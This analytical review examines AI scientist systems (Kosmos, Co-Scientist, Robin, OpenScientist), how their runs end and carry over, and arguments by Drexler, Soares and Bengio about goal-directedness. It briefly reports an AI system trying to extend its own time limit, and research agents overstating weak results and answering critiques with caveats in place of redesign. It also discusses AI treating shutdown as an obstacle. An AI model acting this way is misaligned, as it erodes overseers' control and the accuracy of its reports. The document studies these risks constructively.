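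Mitchener and colleagues present a check of this score, in which variants in the top fifth were 3.3 times as likely to have ChIP-seq support as those in the bottom fifth. But ChIP-seq support adds a point to the score, so high-scoring variants would tend to have more of it even if the score were useless for finding causes of diabetes. A proper check would need evidence that was not used to calculate the score.

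Kosmos next examined five genes near the variant and twelve regulatory proteins whose binding the variant might disrupt. It searched several databases to see whether any of these proteins controlled more of the five genes than expected by chance. It found one significant match (p = 0.042), for ATF3, which controls two of the five genes, *SSR1* and *SNRNP48*. Another match involving ATF3 had p = 0.31.

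A p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence here because Kosmos searched at least five databases for any of twelve proteins. With no real effect to find, five independent tests would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one result below 0.05, and Kosmos probably had more than five opportunities for a false positive. Even correcting for only the two reported matches would raise the p-value to 0.084. Mitchener and colleagues do not report a correction for the number of databases.

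Outside data better support another part of the hypothesis, the role of *SSR1*. A map of regulatory DNA in the pancreas predicts that the region containing the variant controls *SSR1*, and *SSR1* is the only gene in the area whose predicted activity has a strong statistical link to diabetes. Earlier experiments in cells and animals also connected it to insulin. However, none of this supports the role of ATF3. The variant also changes the protein a gene encodes, which is another possible reason for its effect.

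The direction of the effect is unclear too. Mitchener and colleagues write that *SSR1* levels are associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but report a score of −7.2. A negative score would normally mean that higher activity goes with lower risk. Anyone developing a drug from this finding would first need to know whether to increase or decrease *SSR1*.

### The flippase finding

The developers describe only one of the seven discoveries as a new, clinically relevant finding that the researchers who collected the data had missed. It concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region where Alzheimer's disease damages neurons early. Kosmos analysed gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and compared these vulnerable neurons with more resilient ones elsewhere in the cortex.

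Kosmos first found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons of old mice. The gene encodes a flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then found that the gene's activity in these neurons fell with age. It checked whether other flippases compensated for this, but nine of them had declined as well.

Kosmos proposed that, without enough flippases, a fat called phosphatidylserine moves to the outside of the neuron. There it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. In support of this, Kosmos found that genes involved in recognising and swallowing cells were more active in the microglia of old mice.

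The developers checked the finding in three datasets by asking Edison's own data analysis agent to test it in five separate rollouts per dataset. All five supported the finding on the original mouse data and on mouse data from another laboratory, though the changes were smaller in the other laboratory's data. On data from people with and without early signs of Alzheimer's disease, four of the five supported it.

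The second mouse dataset and the human data are valuable because Kosmos had not used them to form the hypothesis. The repeated rollouts add much less because, as in the tau study, the developers told the same agent which claim to test. A sceptical analyst who wrote separate code without knowing the expected answer would provide a stronger check.

All of this evidence also concerns gene activity, so it does not establish that phosphatidylserine appears on the outside of these neurons or that microglia eat them because of it. Researchers could stain ageing neurons for phosphatidylserine, then restore flippase activity in some mice and see whether more neurons survive. In their November 2025 announcement, Rodriques and Hinks said laboratory validation was under way.

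This is still the most promising of Kosmos's new biological findings, because each step led to a prediction Kosmos could check, and the pattern appeared in data from other groups. The tau finding also had some support in a second dataset, but people had helped choose its story.

### An outside audit of Kosmos

Nusrat and Nusrat, who did not help develop Kosmos, gave it three problems in radiation biology and tested its hypotheses against random sets of genes. They judged part of one hypothesis to be well supported, another hypothesis uncertain and the third false.

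The claim judged false was a proposed link between DNA repair genes and the response to radiation. Kosmos had predicted that cells with more active repair genes would respond more strongly, but the correlation was slightly negative. That verdict may be too strong, because only four cell lines had complete data. With four cell lines, even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve, since two of the 24 possible orders produce one. The test could show that Kosmos lacked good evidence for its claim, but it could hardly establish that the claim was false.

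Kosmos also proposed that two genes predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One of them, *OGT*, did no better than many random genes. The other, *CDO1*, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this a real discovery.

That conclusion is a little optimistic. If the dataset covered 20,000 genes, about 80 of them would have correlations at least as strong as that of *CDO1*. Kosmos had picked the gene after analysing these same cell lines, so an unusually high correlation in them is partly to be expected. A test on new cell lines would avoid this problem. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's data and that fresh data would be better.

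The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, ranking pairs of patients by risk using these genes was correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was better than 98% of random 12-gene sets, but 37% of random sets did at least as well when measured by the size of the difference in risk. The result may reflect something general about tumours, such as how quickly their cells divide, rather than these 12 genes.

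Three hypotheses are too few to calculate a reliable success rate, but the audit shows why a scientist should compare an AI system's finding with random alternatives before spending money on it.

### OpenScientist

Some newer evaluations include such checks from the start. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 16 November 2026) presents OpenScientist, an open-source system that searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyses data. The paper's first author, Kaleigh Roberts, also co-authored the Kosmos paper and helped to evaluate Kosmos's output.

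Domain experts evaluated OpenScientist in five case studies. In one, the system used proteins in blood plasma to build a model that predicts survival. Roberts and colleagues tested the model on a group of people whose data they had kept hidden from the system. This is a better test than most in the Kosmos paper, because a model that had only fitted chance patterns in the first group would probably fail in the second.

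The preprint *OpenScientist* (March 2026) covered four case studies. The one on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, included a randomised negative control, a dataset in which any apparent pattern should be meaningless. According to Scripps AI Enablement, a website that summarises the preprint, OpenScientist correctly rejected the patterns in the randomised data, and its hypotheses from the real data held up in a separate group of 162 patients. Mitchener and colleagues do not report giving Kosmos randomised data, although this would be an easy way to find out how often it reports a false discovery.

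The preprint also reports that OpenScientist analyzed blood tests for Alzheimer's disease in 40 minutes, a task that had originally taken scientists several weeks. It identified a form of the tau protein as the best predictor of amyloid deposits on brain scans. The researchers had specified this analysis in advance, so the result shows speed and accuracy more than originality.

Roberts and colleagues developed OpenScientist, so their evaluation is not independent, and it doesn't directly measure how reliable Kosmos or Co-Scientist is. It is useful here mainly as evidence that a similar system can pass tests that the older papers mostly left out.

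### When the original researchers are the judges

The least favourable evidence comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from what a model expects.

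Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could delegate work to subagents. Each had six days, $3,000 for language model calls and further credits for experiments. The researchers scored one resulting paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

The agents did the engineering well. With almost no technical help, they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers.

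The agents' judgment was much worse. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed one of the papers, called its central inference "a huge leap".

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. They needed to redesign the study in response, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. The same problem could affect Co-Scientist, which also relies on AI reviews to improve its ideas. Co-Scientist keeps many competing hypotheses and can return to an earlier one, which might help it avoid committing too soon, but nobody has tested it this way.

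The study has clear limits. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents were general-purpose, and machine learning differs from analysing a biological dataset. However, Kirgis and colleagues chose the questions before the agents started and published the failures. The Kosmos paper presents seven discoveries but does not report how many other attempts its developers made, so readers cannot compare the two success rates.

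### Capability and goals

All of these results are evidence about capability. If Co-Scientist finds a drug that works, it can do a valuable part of drug research, but a system could suggest the same drug, or form a correct hypothesis about phage tails, with or without a goal that persists after the run.

The same caution applies to failures. Kirgis and colleagues' agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers fell short of the standard they were aiming for. The agents had a clear objective and a deadline, but they failed at things a researcher needs to do within that period, such as judging when an experiment is too small to be convincing. The unspent budget therefore doesn't show that they lacked a strong enough goal of their own. A better model might use the whole budget well without having any goal that extends past the deadline.

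The claim about bounded episodes is interesting only if the systems can produce valuable research. The laboratory results and the flippase study support the modest conclusion that a run produces leads worth a scientist's time to test, but they do not show that a run can replace the testing.

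## What ends a run and what carries over to the next

A run can stop when it reaches a limit on time or money, when a scientist has seen enough, or when the software determines that the work is finished. The next run may take the earlier run's results as input, continue its work, or use a model that developers have retrained on those results.

### How runs stop

| System | What ends the computing | What people do then |
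|---|---|---|
| Robin | The last step of a fixed sequence | Test drugs and decide whether to start another round |
| Co-Scientist | The Supervisor, partly on the basis of tournament statistics | Read the overview and choose what to test |
| Kosmos (2025) | The software's judgment that it has met the objective, within about 12 hours | Check the reports |
| Kosmos (2026) | Not stated | Give feedback during the work, or start a new project |
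| The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test | The agents' own decision, within six days and $3,000 | Grade the paper |

Robin has the simplest stopping rule, which is to propose the 30 drugs its workflow calls for. The researchers then decide whether those are enough, and either accept a candidate or ask for another round.

The 2025 version of Kosmos starts writing its reports once it "believes it has completed the research objective", as Mitchener and colleagues put it. Presumably a language model reads the shared record and judges whether the work is complete. This is hard to judge for a question such as why certain neurons are vulnerable to ageing, because there is always something else to test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, warns that self-correction is unreliable without an outside signal. The warning is about AI reviewers, but it also applies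 to a system that decides for itself when to stop.

A run can end too early or go on too long. Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped with a weak paper and more than half of their model budget unspent. Kosmos's tau study produced a less cohesive account after 35 iterations than after eight.

The time scientists spend checking the results matters more than computing cost in deciding whether to run another cycle. At the launch price of $200, each cycle of a 20-cycle run cost about $10, and the collaborators' estimates imply that even the later cycles were each worth about 0.2 months of human work. Based on computing cost alone, Kosmos should almost always continue.

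A system may also need to stop because none of its available explanations is good enough. Suppose it is studying how the body removes a drug, and every model it considers assumes that only the liver is involved, when the kidneys remove half of the drug. Further experiments would only help it choose the least bad model. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that current systems have no verifiable way to refuse to continue in such cases. It proposes adding an auditable "stop and escalate" signal to the loop that chooses the next experiment, so that a person can step in. The paper acknowledges that its method is only modestly better than simpler rules on low-dimensional problems about how the body processes drugs.

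### Stopping early within a fixed limit

A run with a firm 12-hour limit ends when the software marks the work as finished or when 12 hours have passed, whichever comes first. An open-ended run ends only when the software marks the work as finished, which may never happen. With the limit, an error in judging whether the work is finished wastes at most 12 hours of computing.

A time limit reliably ends a run only if the system cannot change it. In 2024, the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's machine learning research system, tried to extend its own time limit, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Developers should enforce the limit with separate software that the agents cannot edit, and apply it to any programs the agents start.

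Kosmos may not have had a firm limit of this kind. Mitchener and colleagues write that it runs "for up to 12 hours", which could refer to a set time limit or just to the longest runs they had seen.

A limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so it also matters who starts the next run and what it inherits.

### Reports and stored records

A report that people read influences later runs the least. In the solar cell study, the warning about an earlier miscalculation reached the new run only because a person put it in the prompt. A persuasive report can affect what scientists do next, but they still decide whether to start another run and what it will investigate.

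When a system stores a record of its work, nobody has to select each lesson to carry over. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record in an automated laboratory for baker's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The software searched about 60,000 known facts about yeast for patterns, then used the patterns to generate 1,933 hypotheses linking amino acids to traits such as resistance to a chemical. Language models designed the experiments, and laboratory machines grew the yeast and measured its growth and chemistry. A database stored the hypotheses, the results and every exchange with the language models.

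One prediction was that the amino acid glutamate would make yeast less resistant to formic acid, but the experiment found the opposite. The software then fitted a statistical model to the experiment's chemical measurements to see which substances best predicted growth. It selected aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had. In a follow-up experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, improving growth by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre. Brunnsåker and colleagues caution that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which may have affected the result.

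The researchers had used another amino acid, proline, as a control in the aminoadipate experiment. The software later generated the hypothesis that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. Before any new experiment, it searched the database and found the control measurements, which showed no such loss of resistance. The laboratory could therefore give the hypothesis a low priority and save the cost of testing it.

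This is an example of carry-over without a persistent goal. The earlier experiment helped answer a question that nobody had asked when it was run, but it did not make the software keep investigating proline. Brunnsåker and colleagues report only one refined hypothesis and one case of reused data, which shows that the method can work but not how it would perform over hundreds of experiments.

At Chalmers, people still prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates of yeast, transferred files between machines that were not on the same network, and reviewed the safety of proposed experiments. They also defined the scope of the research. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes the senior author, Ross King, as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance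 of results and ensuring ethical oversight.

Other systems use records to keep a single long investigation going. DeepScientist, a 2025 system for AI research, kept a memory of its findings during a month-long search. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes Deep Research, which may run for dozens of cycles. After each cycle, the system updates a summary of discoveries, methods and key insights, called the "persistent conversation world state", and uses it to plan the next one. Scientists can steer the investigation as it proceeds.

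This record belongs to one conversation. If a scientist leaves on Friday and chooses to continue on Monday, the summary lets the system resume where it stopped. DeepScientist's memory likewise serves one search, so neither record carries over to other investigations.

A record can contain instructions as well as findings. "Repeat the proline test at a higher dose" makes sense while someone is still studying proline, but it could misdirect a later run on caffeine. Developers could reduce this risk by storing findings separately from instructions and deleting the instructions when a project closes.

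### Projects that resume themselves

A standing project continues without a person having to start each new stretch of work. The redesigned Kosmos has some features of such a project. It sends follow-up emails and, according to White and colleagues, can "run continuously" on a company's internal data to make new discoveries.

The developers call this version persistent, but White and colleagues apply the word to the agent, while Rodriques applies it to the interface where scientists chat with Kosmos and follow its progress. Neither use implies that Kosmos has a goal of its own. A journal alert, for example, can send a scientist new papers every week for ten years just because the scientist once asked for them.

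A standing project can therefore have an objective set from outside and still have no definite end. A scientist could set an expiry date or a maximum number of rounds. Otherwise the project may keep running after everyone has forgotten about it, costing money to study a question that no longer matters.

Kosmos's idle exploration of papers and ideas is harder to classify. White and colleagues say it can also browse social media to find out what people are discussing. If Kosmos explores only while a scientist is working on a related question, the exploration is much like the smaller tasks that the old version set itself. It would be different if Kosmos returned to an abandoned idea months later, after the scientist had moved on. White and colleagues do not say whether starting a new project stops exploration of the old one.

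### What the agreements with Incyte and Pfizer disclose

Retraining a model on past results lets them influence all its later runs, even those without access to the original data. Edison Scientific's agreements with two drug companies appear to describe this kind of retraining, but their public statements include few details about how it would work.

In their May 2026 announcement, Incyte and Edison Scientific say that Incyte's data will be "used to train AI systems that improve over time". Rodriques, Edison's chief executive, adds that every experiment, clinical result and decision "improves the underlying models". Taken literally, these statements mean retraining the models, and Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* reported the deal that way.

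Rodriques gives more detail in his own post on the agreement. One item is titled "Trained on your organization's data" but describes connections to electronic laboratory notebooks, test results and other stored data, which Kosmos could read without any change to its weights. In a separate item, he says that partners can now train the underlying models on their own experimental and reasoning data, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. So Edison says it can retrain Kosmos for a customer, but Rodriques does not say that it has done so for Incyte.

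Edison Scientific announced an agreement with Pfizer in October 2026 that covers areas including cancer and immunology. Edison describes Kosmos's ability to "learn continuously" as core to the collaboration and says every experiment and clinical result will strengthen the whole system, but it names no training method. The "integrated world models" that Kosmos will build from public data and Pfizer's own could simply be stored records. Edison also intends lessons from each drug programme to inform the others, so information will carry over between projects whether or not the model's weights change.

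These statements do not cover how often Edison would retrain the models, which results would count as successes, or whether a customer could go back to an earlier version. They also contain no evidence that Kosmos has improved by learning from a partner's experiments. Incyte and Edison say they will measure the effect on decision quality and long-term productivity, so for now the improvement is a prediction by companies with a commercial interest in it.

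Edison has published more about training on prepared tasks. *Accelerating Science at Scale* (Laurent, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes 250 tasks that Edison built with the chip company NVIDIA. Each task contains a dataset, a hypothesis, an analysis protocol and a scoring guide. An agent earns one or two points for each intermediate result and five for correctly supporting or rejecting the hypothesis. In pilot experiments, training on these tasks improved scores on a related test.

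One training method they name is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times. If four attempts score 4, 6, 10 and 12 points, the average is 8, so training makes choices like those in the last two attempts more likely and those in the first two less likely. The software can grade an attempt as soon as it ends because the scoring guide already contains the answers.

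Pfizer's old experiments could serve the same purpose. A developer could ask a model to predict the result of an experiment from 2015 and grade the answer from the company's files within seconds, so the training episodes would still be short. They would become much longer if training rewarded Kosmos for the results of new experiments it had proposed.

### Learning from results that arrive months later

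Zitnik argues that closing the loop in biomedicine will require AI systems that reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Each of these properties makes training harder.

Feedback is sparse because a laboratory can test only a few drugs. Suppose 30% of the drugs proposed by one version of a model work in the laboratory, and 40% of those proposed by a better version do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need to test about 350 drugs from each version. At ten drugs every six months, one project would take more than 17 years to test 350. Training doesn't need statistical proof at every step, but it needs enough results for real differences to outweigh luck. A company the size of Pfizer has a large advantage because it can combine results from many projects.

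Delay makes it hard to tell which decisions deserve credit. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls this a "long-horizon credit-assignment problem". If a suggestion from Kosmos succeeds in the laboratory six months later, perhaps ten of the run's 202 rollouts contributed to it. Rewarding all 202 equally would also reinforce the dead ends. The developers may also have replaced the model by then, so they would be training a new model on an old one's decisions.

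Zitnik's proposed record, which links each result to the hypothesis behind it, would be a necessary first step. Developers would also need to save the evidence and reasoning that led to each hypothesis. Even then, GRPO would be expensive, because comparing eight attempts at the same drug project could require eight sets of laboratory experiments.

Noise can lead training to reward the wrong behaviour. A drug may fail even when the idea behind it is right, because the dose was too low or the cells were unsuitable. The analysis can also be wrong. A reward based on Finch's first estimate for ripasudil, for example, would have greatly exaggerated the drug's success. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that a discovery is more trustworthy once an independent check has confirmed it, and the same applies to a result that developers use as a reward.

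These are serious practical problems, but people can still define success. *Beyond Fixed Representations* points out that slow experiments have a standard of success, even if the answer takes months.

A stored record avoids most of the difficulty of retraining. A laboratory can add a result the day it arrives, and the next run can read it without anyone deciding how much credit each earlier step deserves. Much of the early "continuous learning" at Incyte and Pfizer may therefore consist of better records, with retraining used for tasks that developers can grade quickly.

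### One drug project with each kind of carry-over

Suppose a company spends January to June looking for an existing drug that reduces scarring in the liver. A scientist starts a 12-hour run in January, and the laboratory tests ten of the drugs it suggests. The results in April show that one drug works and that drug 4 appears to kill the liver cells, but someone had accidentally given those cells ten times the planned dose. A second 12-hour run leads to more tests, which finish in June. In July, a different team begins work on psoriasis, a skin disease.

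| Carry-over | What happens in April | What happens in July | How to remove the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A scientist starts a new run and enters the results that seem useful | The psoriasis run knows nothing about the liver project | Leave the results out of the next prompt |
| Stored record | A scientist starts a new run, which reads all ten results | The psoriasis run finds drug 4 listed as toxic and may reject it | Correct or delete the entry |
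| Standing project | Software detects the results and starts the second run itself | The liver project continues alongside the psoriasis project unless someone closes it | Cancel the project |
| Retraining | Developers save the results for training | The psoriasis run uses weights that the liver results have changed | Restore the old weights, or retrain without the liver results |

If only a report carries over, the system computes for a total of 24 hours over six months, and people connect the two runs. A scientist who knows about the dosing mistake can leave drug 4's result out of the second prompt.

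A stored record passes the mistake to the psoriasis team, who may never have heard of the liver project. But if the record includes the dose, someone can still find and correct the mistake. A stored record could just as well help the psoriasis team avoid a drug that really is toxic.

Each run in the standing project still ends within 12 hours, but the project can continue after that. The scientist could set the project to close on 30 June or after two rounds of tests. The software could also prepare the second list of drugs overnight and wait for a person to approve the experiments.

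Retraining is the hardest to reverse. The false result might make the model slightly less likely to suggest drugs similar to drug 4 for any disease, and nobody could find the mistake by reading the weights. One false result among thousands would probably have little effect, but a repeated error in the laboratory's methods could have a larger one.

Retraining can also lengthen the incentivised episode. If developers reward January's choices according to June's test results, the episode lasts at least five months. Training could then favour a choice that looked poor in January but led to a better drug in June.

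## Whether long runs need a goal of the system's own

Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos work for hours or days at a time on objectives that people give them. A project lasting months might need a system with an aim of its own that it keeps pursuing when things go wrong. K. Eric Drexler and Nate Soares made opposing arguments on this question before any of the three systems existed.

### Drexler's argument for bounded services

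People often picture advanced AI as a single agent that plans everything around one goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking about services instead, meaning tasks that an AI system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft. His argument has four steps:

1. AI services typically deliver a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time.
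2. Developers can provide large services by coordinating smaller ones.
3. Even a highly intelligent system can perform a limited task without having any wider aim.
4. A collection of such systems does not have to behave like one agent with one goal.

If all four are right, AI could carry out very large research projects without a lasting goal in any component or in the whole.

A system with a limited task has little reason to seek wider influence. A translation service, for example, has to produce a good translation quickly and cheaply, so any effort it spent on acquiring more computers would make it worse at its job. Drexler adds that the human organisations and any AI agents using such services may still pursue power and resources.

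He also expects developers to save costs by removing abilities that a service does not need. This doesn't fit current AI scientist systems very well, because they run on general-purpose models such as Gemini and Claude, which can do much more than compare hypotheses. A prompt narrows what the model does in one rollout but leaves its other abilities in place.

Splitting up a task works only if the pieces fit back together. If a project has 20 steps, each building on the one before and each right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so someone or something has to catch the mistakes. Drexler's model includes services that criticise the proposals of others. But criticism helps only if the system acts on it, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents needed to redesign their studies but added caveats to their papers instead.

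Drexler gives several reasons why a group of services need not act as one agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one. Services can also compete, or one can criticise another's plan, and a user can consult either of them. Co-Scientist partly fits this description because its Reflection agent criticises what its Generation agent writes. However, both agents receive the same research goal, so the criticism serves the same end as the proposals.

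Drexler concedes that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single powerful agent, and that such behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. He therefore shows only that a large system of services can lack a goal of its own. Whether Kosmos lacks one depends on how it works.

### Soares's argument that long tasks involve wanting

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, observed that the AI of the time was poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

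He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense that makes no claim about a system's inner states. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but it would be natural to talk about the goals of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

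The argument runs as follows:

1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed, a system has to get past each obstacle and return to the same target.
3. A system that does this reliably wants the target, in the behaviourist sense.
4. The target need not be the one that people trained the system to pursue or asked it for.
5. If the target is different, an attempt to shut the system down is one more obstacle to get past.

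A system probably has to keep adjusting its plan as it works. If a project has 20 experiments with two possible results each, a plan written in advance would have to cover more than a million (2²⁰) sequences of results. Something has to read each result as it arrives and work out what to do next.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some preliminary evidence that adjusting to obstacles matters. It used a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, to predict how well agents would do on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The two scores had a correlation of 0.95, but a generally better model would probably do well on both, and three other simple tests also had correlations above 0.8. The result supports a link between adaptability and success at longer tasks, but it isn't evidence about what an agent is aiming for.

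Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological. In the behaviourist sense, a satellite navigation system that finds a new route after every wrong turn also wants, to a small degree, to reach the destination, but nobody expects it to keep heading for that destination the next day.

The worrying claim is therefore that the target may not be the one people chose. Soares admits that he supports this with even less argument than the rest. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did so by giving them desires for things like food and admiration, and people later invented birth control. This illustrates well how the result of a selection process can differ from what it selected for, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this will happen in AI systems, whose developers can choose the training data and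 test the results.

Soares also does not say how long the target lasts. A system could pursue one question stubbornly for twelve hours and drop it when the run ended. So someone can accept that long tasks involve wanting and still believe that AI can do valuable research without a persistent goal.

A later review of Soares's post suggests three ways to avoid the danger. A system might want to act with integrity more than it wants to complete its task. Developers might design its desire to complete the task so that it never made turning against people look attractive, though the reviewer is sceptical that this is practical. Or people could stay involved in long tasks instead of building systems that complete them alone. Robin takes this last approach, because researchers decide what happens between its rounds. The 2025 version of Kosmos lacked this protection within a run, since nobody could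 intervene until it finished.

### How Kosmos dropped a hypothesis about neurons

In one small, clear example, Kosmos got past an obstacle while searching for patterns shared by the nervous systems of five species. Its eight datasets included each neuron's wiring length, number of synapses and number of partner neurons.

One established idea is that the number of partners per neuron follows a power law, in which very few neurons have an enormous number of partners. Mitchener and colleagues describe how Kosmos fitted exponential, power law and lognormal distributions to the data. The lognormal fitted best, and Kosmos reported that this refuted a universal power law.

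Kosmos also tested how the measurements were related to each other, and this time found a power law. In seven of the eight datasets, the number of synapses S rose with wiring length L approximately as S = c × Lᵇ, where c and b are constants. This is compatible with the lognormal result, because taking logarithms gives log S = log c + b log L. If log L follows a bell curve, which is what lognormal means, then log S does too. Kosmos then proposed that neurons develop through processes whose effects multiply, which is sensible because the product of many random factors tends to be lognormal.

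One obstacle was that Kosmos used a very strict test to compare the distributions from different datasets and wrongly concluded that their shapes differed. The run still reached the main findings because Kosmos also analyzed the data in other ways.

Drexler's account of limited services fits this work well. Fitting three distributions is a small job with a clear end, and the agent could do it without information about how Kosmos would use the result. The shared record and the final report then combined the results. People had already divided up part of the work by choosing the question and preparing eight comparable datasets.

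The case cannot show whether a capable model can do limited tasks without having wider aims, because a model that secretly had such an aim, but no opportunity to act on it, would presumably fit the same curves. Kosmos is also a poor example of Drexler's competing services, because from the outside it looks quite like a single investigator. Its agents contribute to one record and work towards one objective, and the paper does not describe any agent assigned to attack the others' conclusions.

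Soares's account also partly fits. When results ruled out an idea, Kosmos tried something else and stayed on the researchers' question, so in his behaviourist sense it wanted to find shared principles. But the obstacle was mild, because hypotheses often fail in research and the developers designed the cycle of tasks to deal with that. The data also stayed the same throughout, whereas a laboratory project may be disrupted when a supplier closes or a freezer breaks down.

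The study doesn't support the claim that the system's goal will differ from the one people gave it. It can't rule this out either, because one run on one question would look the same whether Kosmos had only the researchers' goal or also had another that happened to require the same analyses.

### Whether the aim belongs to the model, the system or the prompt

Researchers can test where the aim lies by changing one part of the system and seeing whether it still pursues the same aim. Mitchener and colleagues did this incidentally when they repeated the run with older models to rule out memorised answers, and Kosmos again found both the lognormal distributions and the scaling law. The pursuit therefore did not depend on one particular model, although models trained in similar ways could share a hidden aim as well as a skill.

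According to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a language model that has only learned to reproduce human text is not goal-directed, but software can use it in a goal-directed way by writing a goal into its input at every step. They add that developers typically give models some goal-directedness through further training, in which the model learns to follow instructions and earns rewards for answers people like. The models in a commercial research system usually have this training, so the system's direction may not all come from the prompt.

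Within a run, most of the persistence comes from the software around the models. Without the shared record, Kosmos would have no information in the next cycle that the power law had failed, and might test it again. Kosmos as a whole therefore seems to pursue the aim during the run, but that aim comes from the scientist's prompt.

This supports an objection to reassuring claims about short rollouts. Two hundred short rollouts can add up to a single pursuit that no one would notice by examining each one separately, just as a factory's night shift can finish what the day shift started even if no worker knows the whole plan. Kosmos may therefore have an aim even though each of its agents stops after half an hour.

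But the next prompt replaces this aim. If the next scientist asks about solar cells, the system investigates those. Critics of Soares have made the related point that a system good at working out how to achieve X may be just as good at working out how to achieve Y. If so, its user can change its aim by asking for something else. Many serious worries about AI concern aims that people cannot notice or change.

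I think the reply is right about the 2025 version of Kosmos, as far as anyone can tell from the published runs, but it has two limits. It holds only if the aim is stored solely in the prompt. A standing project, or a model retrained on past results, could keep an aim even after the prompt changed. The reply also doesn't cover harm during a run. A much more capable system might do something destructive to complete an assigned task, even if its aim ended with the run.

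Kosmos has at least one tendency that persists when the prompt changes. It often treats statistically significant results as scientifically important, which contributes to the rabbit holes its developers warn about. This slightly resembles Soares's prediction, since a significant result often accompanies a valuable discovery without being one. But a bad habit of judgment is not a goal. Researchers could test for a goal by telling Kosmos to ignore very small effects, even statistically significant ones. If it complied, the tendency would be a default that users can override. If it kept finding ways around the instruction across many runs, the case for a goal would be much stronger.

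### How Scientist AI differs from the existing systems

Bengio and colleagues want to avoid these problems by building a Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI can pose the dangers that concern them only if it has all three pillars of agency, which they identify as intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its actions would be limited to calculating the probabilities of answers to questions.

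It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data and assign a probability to each. An inference machine would use all of these theories to answer questions. This world model has little in common with the one in Kosmos, which Mitchener and colleagues describe as a shared store of findings, with no mention of probabilities.

A Scientist AI would choose experiments by how much they were likely to reduce uncertainty. For example, the question about the cooled mouse brains was whether they recycled old nucleotides or made new ones. If both explanations are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. An experiment would remove none of it if both explanations predicted the same result. A measurement of nucleotide production over time might have a 0.9 probability of coming out high if the brains were making new nucleotides, and 0.1 if they were recycling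 old ones. It would remove about 0.53 bits on average. The system would favour this measurement whichever explanation was correct, because the calculation gives no extra weight to either answer.

| | Proposed Scientist AI | Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Eventually from scratch, to estimate probabilities | General-purpose language models |
| Main output | The probability of an answer, with explanations | Ranked hypotheses, drug candidates or reports |
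| Competing theories | Keeps many, weighted by probability | Develops or reports the ones that seem best |
| Memory | None between queries | Records that carry results between steps of a project |
| Next step | The experiment likely to be most informative | What the models or workflow select for the objective |
| Who acts on it | People run or simulate the experiment | People do laboratory work; agents run their own analyses |

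The most important difference here is memory. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it, so each query to a Scientist AI would start afresh and the same query would always produce the same result. They write that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. Kosmos does almost exactly this in every cycle, so by their standards it is an agent during a run, even if it keeps nothing afterwards.

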